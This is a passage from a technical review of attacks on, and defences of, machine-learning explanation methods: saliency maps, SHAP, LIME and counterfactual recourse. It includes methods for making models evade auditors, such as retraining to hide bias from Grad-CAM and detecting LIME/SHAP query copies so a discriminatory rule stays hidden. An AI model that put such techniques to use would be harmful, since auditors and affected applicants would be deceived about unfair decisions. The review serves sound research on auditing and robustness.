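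The constant method and the gradient of the sexist bank's disguised credit model both satisfy every definition in Noppel and Wressnegger's hierarchy. The gradient does so because the credit model is linear, which makes its misleading weights the same for every applicant. The definitions cover attacks that alter an input after the model is in place. An auditor therefore can't tell from a certificate that a model meets these definitions whether the provider rigged the model beforehand.

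### The defender's dilemma

No definition in the hierarchy suits every attacker, even among attackers who alter inputs. Noppel and Wressnegger show this by following a defender who tries to improve her choice of definition.

Prediction-preserving attacks change a model's explanation but keep its predicted class. To guard against them, a definition of robustness only needs to require similar explanations for nearby inputs of the same class. Joint attacks change both the explanation and the class, so this definition misses them because it doesn't apply to pairs of inputs in different classes. Covering joint attacks means dropping the class restriction and requiring similar explanations for all nearby inputs.

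This helps the explanation-preserving attacker. In the cancerous mole example, the attacker had to work to keep the saliency map on the patch where a doctor would look, but the defence now keeps it there.

The defender could add a rule that the explanation must change by more than some threshold whenever the class changes. The doctor would then see an unfamiliar map and might become suspicious. But some joint attackers have no particular target and only want an explanation as different as possible from the original, and the new rule guarantees them a large change.

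This last step seems less damaging than the one before it. If the predicted class has changed, the model's reasons probably have too, so a different explanation may accurately reflect a successful attack on the prediction. Measuring only the distance between two explanations cannot distinguish a justified change from a forged one. A defender who could check faithfulness would require the explanation to match what the model did with the input it received, and this requirement would be the same against all three attackers.

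The defender has another option if the model's class cannot change within the distance $\delta$. The definitions with and without the class restriction then coincide there, and an attacker confined to that distance can mount only a prediction-preserving attack, not an explanation-preserving or joint one. To this extent, explanation robustness depends on prediction robustness. Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how far the requirements for different attackers conflict in practice.

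### When correct advice has to jump

Rejected applicants want recourse, which is advice on how to change their own features to get a better result. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that this advice sometimes has to change sharply between very similar inputs. All the definitions treat such changes as a defect, which is a mistake for this common use of explanations.

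They read an attribution as a direction, so that a positive number for a feature means "raise it". A person at $x$ can move at most a distance $\delta$ and needs a certain improvement, for instance an increase in the score of at least $\tau$. Let $T(x)$ be the set of points within her reach that give her this. The attribution $\varphi(x)$ provides recourse if it points towards one of them:

$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \text{ in } T(x)$$

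The length of the attribution does not matter, and if no change within her reach would help her, any attribution is allowed. The robustness requirement is also mild, because the attribution only has to be continuous. It can change arbitrarily steeply, as long as it does not jump.

An attribution must jump at 0 if it is to help everybody when $f(x) = x^2$, the target is $\tau = 1$ and the permitted move is $\delta = 1$. Someone at 0.1 can go up to 1.1, which raises her score from 0.01 to 1.21, a gain of 1.20. Going down takes her only to −0.9, where her score is 0.81 and her gain is 0.80, so she must go up. By symmetry, someone at −0.1 must go down. The attribution is therefore positive to the right of 0 and negative to the left, and if it is continuous it must equal zero at 0. But a person at 0 can reach her target by going either way, so an attribution of zero does not help her.

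A larger permitted move does not remove the conflict. With $\delta = 1.5$, either direction works for everyone between about −0.42 and 0.42, but the attribution still has to cross zero somewhere in that range. A smaller permitted move, such as $\delta = 0.5$, does remove it. Nobody between −0.75 and 0.75 can then reach the target, so the attribution can cross zero there without denying anyone a direction that works.

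The general theorem says that for any $\delta$ and any target there is a continuous model for which no attribution method both provides recourse and is continuous. It assumes that the person's satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the change, that some change in output would satisfy her where an unchanged output would not, and that she can move along some straight line longer than $\delta$. These assumptions are weak, but the theorem establishes the conflict for some models, not all. Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most non-trivial models, since adding a single quadratic feature to a linear model can be enough to cause it.

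The theorem applies to every method that returns a single direction, and existing methods fail in different ways. For the function $x^2$, SmoothGrad returns $2x$, which is continuous but gives a person at 0 no direction to move in. Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it exists, so they must be discontinuous. For example, if a model accepts everyone outside a circle, the shortest way out points in opposite directions on the two sides of the centre.

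Integrated Gradients is continuous too and can fail over a whole range of inputs. Suppose a person wants to lower $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, which peaks at 0, and the baseline is 0. The attribution is $f(x) - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at the peak. If the permitted move is 1, a person at 1.5 who treats the negative sign as a direction and moves left raises her output from 0.11 to 0.78. Nobody should read Integrated Gradients' numbers as directions. The rejected loan applicant's attribution for income was −1, and it would be absurd to tell her to earn less. But this defense doesn't apply to methods whose purpose is to give directions, such as counterfactual explanations.

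There are ways around the theorem. Single directions can be both useful and continuous if the set of accepted inputs is convex, so that each rejected person has exactly one nearest accepted point. Linear classifiers meet this condition because their accepted inputs lie on one side of a flat boundary, but few neural networks are so simple. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of directions, such as "up or down" for the person at 0. The theorem also does not rule out explanations that satisfy only the weaker similarity constraint. For example, an attribution of −0.01 to the left of 0 and 0.01 to the right always points the correct way and never changes by more than 0.02, so it would satisfy the definition even though the advice reverses at 0.

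Where recourse and continuity conflict, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first. An attacker can still exploit the resulting jump in the advice. If he changes the recorded value of the person at 0.1 to −0.1, she gets advice to go down, which is right for −0.1 but leaves her 0.20 short of her target. No method can smooth out the jump without giving someone else advice that fails.

### What an attribution cannot tell

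The second impossibility result concerns whether people can use attributions to answer their questions at all. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution lets someone infer how the model's output responds to a small change in one feature.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP both are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

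Completeness is what causes the trouble, as a model with a single feature shows. There is only one attribution, so it must equal the whole difference $f(x) - f(x')$. Take $x = 1$ and the baseline $x' = 0$, and compare three continuous models made of straight pieces:

| Model | From 0 to 0.8 | From 0.8 upwards | Attribution at 1 | If the feature rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | $x$ | 1 | output rises |
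| B | $1.5x$ | $2 - x$ | 1 | output falls |
| C | $1 - 0.25x$ | $x$ | 0 | output rises |

A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. C responds exactly as A does near 1, but its attribution is zero, which many users would take to mean that the feature has no influence.

Suppose a user has to use the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls. If she answers "falls" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 1, she is right about B with probability $p$ and right about A with probability $1 - p$. She could do as well without looking at the attribution. The theorem extends this to any pair of behaviours near $x$ and any number of features, so no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing.

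The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small interval in question, as an all-black reference image normally does. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. The theorem does not apply when a user knows more than this about her model, for instance that it is linear.

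The proof also shows that, for any model and any applicant, there is a model that behaves the same way near that applicant and gives the chosen feature any attribution the provider likes. Unlike the disguises of Anders and colleagues, which kept the predictions for all real data, this construction may change the decisions about people far from the applicant.

A worst-case guarantee does not show what happens with typical models. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong for between a quarter and half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and checked the attributions by shifting one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient,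 SmoothGrad and LIME, which depend on the model's behaviour close to the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was about as good as random guessing. However, the image test treated single pixels as features, while users of saliency maps usually care about regions.

The theorem does not rule out using the gradient for questions about very small changes, which the gradient answers reliably. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of the models that are this sensitive, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach will not work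 for whole images.

This partly supplies the missing label. Once someone has settled on a question, the answer is a fact about the model, and she can score an explanation against it. The second premise holds in this form: the standard for testing an explanation's robustness depends on the model and on what the recipient wants to know, whereas a single list of labels can test any model's predictions.

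### Later work on the impossibility results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues mainly show that simple summaries cannot capture complicated models. It proves that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it proposes assigning importance to groups of features instead. In the segregated city, a grouped explanation would give all the importance to income and neighbourhood together. That is true of both the bank that lends by income and the bank that lends by neighbourhood, so the explanation would not mislead the auditor, but it would not help her tell the two banks apart.

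Researchers also debate the axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual ones, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions. A user unhappy with SHAP is therefore unlikely to gain much by switching to another method that satisfies the same axioms.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A stable ranking stays the same when the model is swapped for an equivalent one, and a complete ranking orders every pair of features. In the example of the two banks in the segregated city, the models make identical decisions about real applicants, so a stable ranking must be the same for both, but a faithful one must put income first for one bank and neighbourhood first for the other. Averaging the two explanations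 gives (0.5, 0.5), which is stable but incomplete, because the features are tied.

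## Attacks through the input, and whether protecting predictions is enough

Researchers devised adversarial training to stop attackers who can only alter inputs. The third premise is that an attacker can still distort a model's explanations after the developer has made its predictions robust, and it is easiest to doubt for this kind of attacker. Several groups designed training methods specifically for explanations, but when a team in Karlsruhe compared such methods with ordinary adversarial training in 2026, ordinary adversarial training mostly did better.

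### The first attacks

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, were among the first to attack explanations through the input. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly, and changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. One attack lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest. Another moved the centre of the highlighted area as far as possible. A third shifted importance to a region the attacker chose. In a picture of a trailer truck, for instance, the highlighted area of the saliency map moved to a cloud above the truck, while the label stayed the same.

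To measure the damage, they counted how many of the 1,000 most important pixels were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. Random noise of the same size left less than 30% of them there on average for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares the network's activations with those on a reference input. A person looking at the maps would have noticed less, because noise reshuffled individual pixels without much changing the overall shape. The deliberate attacks displaced far more of the top pixels than noise did, and changed the overall shape far more. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

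The same weakness affects explanations that point to training examples instead of pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell roses from sunflowers and asked which training photographs had most influenced each decision. After they attacked the test photograph, an average of only two of the five most influential training photographs remained in the top five.

They explain part of this by the sheer number of input features. Take a model whose score depends on a weighted sum of the features, $S = g(w \cdot x)$. If the attacker shifts every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the importance of each feature changes by the proportion

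$$\epsilon\,\Big(\sum_i |w_i|\Big)\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

With $D$ equal weights and a weight vector of length one, the weights sum to $\sqrt{D}$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072, so the same small shift has seven times the effect on the photograph. The CIFAR-10 pictures were indeed harder to attack. But in this simple model every feature's importance changes by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. An attacker can reorder the features only in a more complicated network.

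Ghorbani and colleagues also gave evidence for the third premise, but it is weaker than it looks. In the simple model, the shift that most changes the explanation is also the one that most changes the prediction, but this is not true in a deeper network. They compared the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and described them as orthogonal, or at right angles. Training a network to resist a push in one direction would then seem to leave it exposed in the other. However, in a space of 3,072 dimensions, two directions picked at random are typically within a degree or two of a right angle.

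A year later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, attacked predictions and explanations together. Theirs was an explanation-preserving attack, with the wrong label chosen at random. It matters because people had hoped to catch adversarial examples by their odd-looking maps. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, two large classifiers and four explanation methods that work in quite different ways:

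- the plain gradient
- CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM
- RTS, which trains a second network to draw the map
- MASK, which searches for the smallest region whose removal damages the prediction.

The attacks changed the label in 96% to 100% of cases. The researchers compared the maps before and after each attack by dividing the area that both highlighted by the area that at least one highlighted, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. The average score was above 0.5 for all four explanation methods and above 0.9 for RTS. Ordinary adversarial examples produced maps that were easy to tell from the originals. The attack worked equally well on a competition-winning classifier for seven skin diseases, with scores above 0.62. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a gap between the classifier and the explanation method, because the map describes only part of what drives the prediction and an attacker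 can therefore manipulate the two separately.

### What the attacker has to know

In both studies, the attacker had the model's parameters, which few outsiders have. However, *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes an explanation-preserving attack that requires neither the target model's parameters nor its gradients. It combines attacks developed on other models with queries to the target.

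*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a prediction-preserving attack that needs even less. The attacker sees only the model's predictions and explanations, and alters the picture in a single step. Suppose the model labels a photograph "dog" and its second guess is "cat". The attacker takes the details that the explanation method highlights in a picture of a cat and blends them very faintly into the dog photograph.

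They tried this on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B16, and measured the change in the explanation as a percentage of the original explanation's total. At a blending strength of 3%, with a tenth of the features altered, explanations from a SHAP variant changed by 38% on ResNet-18 and by 72% on ViT-B16. Each model's confidence in its label changed by about one percentage point.

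Gaussian noise achieved 35% and 32% in the same test. On ResNet-18, the attack was hardly better than noise, and it was worse when only 1% of the features were altered (12% against 15%). Ghorbani and colleagues had found much the same with random noise eight years earlier. An attacker who only wants to spoil an explanation may need to know nothing about the model. But the *EXIAA* attacker cannot choose what the new explanation will look like. Someone who wants a bank's model to appear to rely on religion needs much more control.

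One comparison in the paper supports the third premise. At the strongest blending, with a fifth of the features altered, ViT-B16's confidence moved less than ResNet-18's (6.5 percentage points against 9.6), but its saliency maps changed more (119% against 82%). Pesce and colleagues infer that the transformer's robustness to noise does not seem to carry over to its explanations. But the two networks differ in their whole design, and the researchers left tests of networks trained against such attacks to later work.

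### Averaging, combining and certifying

Since random noise alone can disturb an explanation, one defence is to average the explanations of many noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. Using 50 copies shrinks the random part of the result by a factor of about seven, the square root of 50, which makes the explanation repeatable. Averaging also makes a deliberate attack harder, as Dombrowski and colleagues found, but an attacker can still target the average.

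Averaging also makes it possible to prove limits on how much an attack can change an explanation. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine and colleagues, 2019) derives a certificate, or guarantee, for the overlap between the $K$ most important features before and after an attack. The certificate applies to one particular input and holds against every attack up to a given size. If the gap between the $i$-th largest averaged score and the $(2K-i)$-th largest is wide enough, at least $i$ of the top $K$ features stay in the top $K$.

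For example, take $K = 1000$ and $i = 600$. For the overlap to fall below 600, at least 401 pixels must leave the top 1,000, so at least one of them must have ranked 600th or better. Another 401 must replace them, at least one of which must have ranked below 1,400th. The gap between the scores at those two ranks would therefore have to close. Averaging limits how fast a score can change, so if the gap is wide, a small change to the picture cannot close it.

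The guarantee weakens as the attack gets larger. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, moving the picture a distance $r$ changes an averaged score by at most about $0.4\,r/\sigma$, so two pixels can swap places only if their scores are within $0.8\,r/\sigma$ of each other. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 of their range moves it a distance of 1.74. By this rough bound, two pixels are then guaranteed to keep their order only if their scores differ by more than $1.4/\sigma$. Scores can't differ by more than 1, so $\sigma$ would have to be larger than the whole range from black to white, and such noise would leave little of the picture. A sharper bound lowers the required $\sigma$ somewhat. Where the certificate applies, it guarantees that the explanation is stable, but not that it is faithful.

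Another defence, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, is to use several explanation methods at once. They found that an altered picture that fools one method often fails to fool a method of a different type. A defender could also pick a method at random from the more than 150 published. The methods have to be substantially different, however, because the network that Anders and colleagues altered to display the number 42 fooled three gradient-based methods at once. Disagreement between methods is also weak evidence of an attack, because they disagree about models that nobody has manipulated, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about the diabetes patient's body mass index.

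An attacker may also learn which methods the defender uses. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a different defence, a detector that simplifies the picture, for instance by smoothing it, and checks whether the label changes. Depending on its settings, the detector caught 75% to 99% of the altered pictures in their tests with MASK and RTS. When they adapted the attack to evade the detector, the figure fell to between 3% and 52%, and the saliency maps still looked normal. An ensemble needs to withstand attacks adapted to it before anyone relies on it.

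### Ordinary adversarial training against attacks on explanations

In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) directly examine whether protecting predictions is enough. Two of the four researchers, Noppel and Wressnegger, also developed the classification of attacks and the definitions of robustness described earlier, so the strongest evidence against the premise comes from people who have spent years showing how fragile explanations are.

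The experiments used three copies of ResNet20, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10, with Grad-CAM as the explanation method. Without defences, the networks classified about 92% of the test pictures correctly. The attacker had full access to the model, could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, and tuned the attack separately for each defended network.

The attacker had six possible goals: an ordinary adversarial example, an explanation-preserving attack, and targeted and untargeted versions of both the prediction-preserving attack and the joint attack. In the targeted versions, the attacker tried to make the saliency map show a square. In the untargeted versions, he tried to make it differ as much as possible from the original map.

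Three of the nine defences are standard forms of adversarial training that ignore explanations. PGD-AT is the procedure given by the formula in the opening section. TRADES also penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and the altered picture, and MART makes this penalty heavier for pictures that the model classifies with low confidence. Hahnemann and colleagues built an explanation-aware version of each, marked with an X, which attacks the explanation during training and penalises the damage. The other three defences come from earlier work on protecting explanations. RAR resembles the X versions, CRC trains the model so that its explanations withstand random noise, and ATEX trains it on pictures shifted in directions that hardly affect the output.

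Explanation-aware training has no label for the correct explanation. The Karlsruhe team used the undefended model's explanation of the unaltered picture in its place. They then needed to measure several things separately:

- The fooling rate is the share of pictures for which the attacker's saliency map comes close enough to his target. Seven people judged a sample of maps, and the researchers chose the threshold that best matched the majority's verdicts.
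- Vulnerability is the average distance between a model's explanations of the altered picture $\tilde{x}$ and of the original picture $x$.
- Fidelity is the average distance between the explanations that the undefended model $f$ and the defended model $f^*$ give for the same unaltered picture. Despite the name, a low value is good.

With $d$ as the mean squared difference between two maps, the last two are

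$$\text{Vul} = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(g(f^*, \tilde{x}),\, g(f^*, x)\big)\big], \qquad \text{Fid} = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(g(f, x),\, g(f^*, x)\big)\big]$$

Fidelity is meant to expose a method that always gives the same explanation, which would have a perfect vulnerability score. Fidelity differs from faithfulness, though, because a faithful explanation changes if retraining has changed what the model bases its predictions on.

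The table gives the results for targeted prediction-preserving attacks. The times are for one pass over the training data.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Fooling rate | Fidelity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0 | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.044 | 91 s |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.036 | 96 s |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.047 | 95 s |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.099 | 607 s |
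| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.045 | 589 s |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.095 | 606 s |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.093 | 612 s |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.050 | 757 s |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.108 | 120 s |

All three kinds of ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated the attack, with a fooling rate that Hahnemann and colleagues round to 0% in their text. These methods don't use explanations during training and take about a sixth as long to train as the X versions, yet they beat every specialised defence except X-TRADES. Against untargeted attacks, they reduced vulnerability from 0.329 to between 0.017 and 0.023, followed by X-TRADES at 0.037. Under targeted joint attacks, they kept the fooling rate at or below 0.1%.

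With the explanation-aware methods, a defender also has to pick a target explanation to train against, and the attacker may use a different one. This mattered little when the researchers trained models against a map that highlighted the left half of the picture and attacked them with one that highlighted the right half, and vice versa. The fooling rate never rose above 1%.

### The price, and what stays exposed

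Ordinary adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 8% to between 20% and 25%. A hospital or a bank would hesitate to accept that increase just to protect its explanations.

X-TRADES is a much better choice for a defender who cares only about targeted attacks on explanations, because it stopped them while lowering accuracy by four percentage points. This result does not fit well with Hahnemann and colleagues' conclusion that explanation-aware training currently brings little to no benefit. However, the same X-TRADES model classified only 10% of pictures correctly under ordinary adversarial examples, so a model can have well-protected explanations and almost unprotected predictions. In these experiments, protecting predictions also helped protect explanations, but not the reverse.

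Even the predictions of the ordinarily trained models were only partly safe. Under explanation-preserving attacks, these models classified between 31% and 38% of the pictures correctly, while the saliency maps barely changed (vulnerability was about 0.017). For more than six pictures out of ten, the recipient would see a wrong label with a normal-looking map, so the doctor who checks the map of the altered mole would get no warning from it. This is the defender's dilemma again, and although fully robust predictions would end it, no defence in the study came close to providing them.

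### How much weight the result can bear

The study is a working paper, submitted for publication, and covers one small network, one dataset of tiny pictures and one explanation method. But it involved 435 trained models and about 16,000 hours of computation on graphics processors. The researchers also tried to make their attacks strong, because weak attacks make a defence look better than it is. A joint attack that simply pushed the undefended model away from the right label had a fooling rate of only 23%. Aiming at the model's second guess instead raised the rate to 99%. All the attacks used the same basic search algorithm, however, and a better one might be more effective against the defended models.

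The comparison with the specialised defences is less reliable than the fooling rates. RAR's designers made it for Integrated Gradients, and ATEX's designers tested it mainly on plain gradients. The Karlsruhe team also took its settings for ATEX and CRC from earlier publications, none of which concerned Grad-CAM. The team reports that it found no good settings for X-PGD-AT and X-MART against prediction-preserving attacks. Fooling rates near 100% after so much training suggest that the training went wrong. X-TRADES shows that explanation-aware training can work, and other teams may get the rest to work too.

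Nobody knows yet why ordinary adversarial training helps so much. Mathematically, it doesn't have to help. The ripples in the rippled function hardly affect the output, so adversarial training would have almost nothing to correct, and the gradient would still vary sharply. If real networks behave better, it must be because training that removes large changes in the output also tends to remove the small ripples.

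Grad-CAM may also be a special case. ResNets end by averaging each activation map and adding up the averages with fixed weights. For a raw class score, the gradients that Grad-CAM uses are therefore constants, and the saliency map depends on the picture only through the activations, which also determine the prediction. Training that stabilizes the prediction could easily stabilize the activations and the map too. This would not help a method that uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, which the ripples distort. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is a reason to test plain gradients and Integrated Gradients before assuming that they benefit as much. Hahnemann and colleagues left other methods to later work because of the cost.

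### Robust models and clearer saliency maps

Older research makes a wider benefit plausible. Ghorbani and colleagues cited work by Ross and Doshi-Velez, and by Dong and colleagues, that linked robust predictions to better interpretability. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such findings. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised large input gradients during training, which made predictions more robust and attributions more coherent. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training makes a network attend to shapes in a way that resembles human perception.

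But a clear saliency map may not be a faithful one. Some researchers require an explanation to change when someone perturbs the model or its training labels. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, do not meet this requirement.

Chen and colleagues raise a related objection to all training for stable explanations: a network can have a perfectly stable saliency map and still rely on the background. Their own method combines adversarial training with two penalties, one for unstable Grad-CAM maps and one for maps that differ from a reference picture of the important regions. To avoid paying people to mark those regions, they use a greyscale copy of the photograph as the reference. On eight image collections, they report 37% higher accuracy under attack than competing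 methods, with 16% more training time. On LabelMe, their model classified 56% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 7% for the best competing method.

These results do not contradict the Karlsruhe study, because the two hardly overlap. The attacks in the main experiments target predictions, so those experiments do not measure how well the method protects explanations. The main comparison also omits PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, although the Karlsruhe results make them the most important methods to compare against.

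The reference picture is also a concern, because Anders and colleagues used the same technique, a penalty that pulls the map towards a chosen image, to make a network's map display the number 42. Chen and colleagues do check whether the highlighted regions matter, by removing them and measuring how far the model's confidence drops. On one set of wildlife photographs, confidence dropped by 86 percentage points for their network, compared with 55 for a network with standard training. On other datasets, the advantage was small or a competing method did better.

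### How far the premise holds

If the attacker can only alter inputs, the third premise is false as a general rule. For Grad-CAM on small pictures, protecting the predictions also protected the explanations against every attack that tried to change them, and protected them better than the predictions themselves. The premise holds only in a weaker form, that protecting predictions does not guarantee stable explanations. The rippled function has robust predictions but unstable explanations, and nobody can infer from a Grad-CAM result how Integrated Gradients will behave on a large photograph, or SHAP on a loan application.

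For a developer who fears only altered inputs, ordinary adversarial training is still the sensible place to start, if she can accept the loss of accuracy. She should then attack her own model's explanations, using the explanation method she plans to rely on, because no theorem yet makes this test unnecessary. This assumes that the developer wants the explanations to be true. The provider carries out adversarial training on its own model, so the training doesn't protect the recipient of an explanation against a provider who has rigged that model.

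## When the model or the explaining system has been rigged

The fourth premise is that the attacker is often the provider. A bank that discriminates by district wants accurate predictions but a false explanation of them, and it controls the model, the training and usually the explanation method. Providers rarely have a reason to attack the predictions themselves. A bank loses money if its loan model misjudges who will repay, so it has good reason to adopt any defence that works. A vendor might exaggerate its model's accuracy, but a customer with labelled test data can catch that.

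A provider can alter the model so that even an explanation method that has not been rigged gives misleading results, or leave the model unchanged and replace the explaining system. The provider can also be a victim, if an outside supplier has delivered a tampered model.

### Altering the model

Heo and colleagues imagine a lazy developer who discovers that his income-prediction model uses race. He leaves the bias in and retrains the model so that its explanations hide it. A regulator finds that the model is accurate on test data, runs an explanation method and sees no sign that it uses race. She can't compare the explanations with those of the original model, because she has never had it.

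Their main experiments used three ImageNet classifiers and two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and LRP. They added a penalty on the explanations to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. One version pushed the highlighted area to the edges of the picture, whatever the picture showed. On 10,000 test pictures, this succeeded for 82% to 97% of the Grad-CAM maps, depending on the network. Another version swapped the explanations of two classes, so that the map for "African elephant" highlighted a fire truck elsewhere in the picture. This worked for about 95% of test pictures on one network with LRP, and almost never on another. Across all versions, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

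Retraining might also have changed what the networks rely on, in which case the new explanations could be true. Heo and colleagues tested this on one network by disturbing pixels in the order of importance given by an explanation and measuring how fast the predictions got worse. When the order came from the original explanations, the predictions of the original and retrained networks worsened at almost the same rate. When it came from the new explanations, both networks' predictions worsened more slowly than when pixels were disturbed in random order. The retrained network therefore still used much the same evidence as before, even though its explanations highlighted different pixels.

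Adversarial training did not prevent the manipulation. Heo and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and continued that training while moving its Grad-CAM maps to the frame. The network kept its accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures, so a provider can offer well-protected predictions with false explanations. SmoothGrad was harder to fool. Manipulating it convincingly lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses) by about ten percentage points, which an auditor would probably notice.

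### Queries that give the auditor away

An auditor who can only query the model can still use LIME or SHAP, but the altered copies they send often give her away.

Suppose LIME adds random noise to both features in the original loan example, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is 1 for residents of the district and 0 for everyone else. Almost every copy then has an impossible district value, such as 0.37. The bank can exploit this with a model that has two rules:

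$$e(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 - 2x_2 - 3 & \text{if } x_2 \text{ is 0 or 1} \\ x_1 - 4 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every real applicant gets the old score, so the bank still rejects the woman from the district. But the second rule scores almost all the inputs LIME tests, so LIME assigns a coefficient of 1 to income and practically 0 to the district.

A careful auditor would restrict the copies to whole numbers, but they can still differ from real data in subtler ways. SHAP replaces some of an applicant's values with values from a background sample, which may produce a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a classifier to recognise the copies. Their system applies a biased rule to inputs the classifier judges to be real and an unbiased rule to the rest.

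The researchers tested the attack on three datasets: criminal records and risk scores for 6,172 Florida defendants (COMPAS, named after the commercial tool that produced the scores), crime figures for 1,994 American communities, and records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased rule used only race, or only gender for the German data. The innocent rule used one or two decoy features. For the first two datasets, the researchers invented decoys uncorrelated with race. For the German data, they used the size of loan payments relative to income. They held back a tenth of each dataset for testing.

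| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME ranks the decoy first (one decoy) | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP no longer ranks race or gender first (one decoy) | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP no longer ranks race first (two decoys) | 67% | 71% | – |
| Same decisions as the biased rule, model built to fool LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same decisions as the biased rule, model built to fool SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

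The attack worked almost perfectly against LIME. The results against SHAP are weaker than the ranking figures suggest, because the disguised model disagreed with the racist rule on up to a quarter of the real cases. An innocent rule unrelated to race should agree with the racist one about half the time by chance. If so, a disagreement rate of 25% means the innocent rule was used for about half of the real communities. A provider in this position would have hidden the bias partly by applying the racist rule less often.

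The attacker also has to know which method the auditor will use. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing LIME's settings did not help the auditor. The attack's success depended on how well the provider's classifier recognised the copies, measured by an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the classifier catches most copies and raises few false alarms. LIME became very vulnerable above a score of about 0.8. The attack began to work against SHAP at about 0.45, but only a very accurate classifier could hide the bias completely.

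### Repairs to LIME and SHAP

Several groups have since changed how the two methods choose their artificial inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe a version of SHAP by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues that samples from the neighbourhood of the applicant's own record, and a version of LIME by Shrotri and colleagues that lets the user rule out impossible inputs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja use data generators to make the inputs more realistic for both methods. Carmichael and Scheirer instead leave the methods unchanged and discard abnormal inputs before computing the explanation. In the experiments that Baniecki and Biecek summarise, such changes made the explanations harder to fool. *SHLIME* (2025) also tries to foil this attack, using the COMPAS results as its reference point, so researchers were still working on the problem almost six years later.

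More realistic copies make it harder for the model to behave differently under audit, but the auditor may also learn less from them. In the segregated city, a realistic copy must keep income and neighbourhood wealth equal, so the auditor cannot use such copies to find out which of the two the bank uses. Anders and colleagues' projection method had the same drawback.

### Advice that is cheaper for one group

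Auditors also use counterfactual explanations to check for discrimination. If rejected women must change much more than rejected men before a lender approves them, the model may be unfair to women even if every explanation is correct. The cost of recourse, the usual measure of this burden, is the distance between the applicant's record and the record that would be approved.

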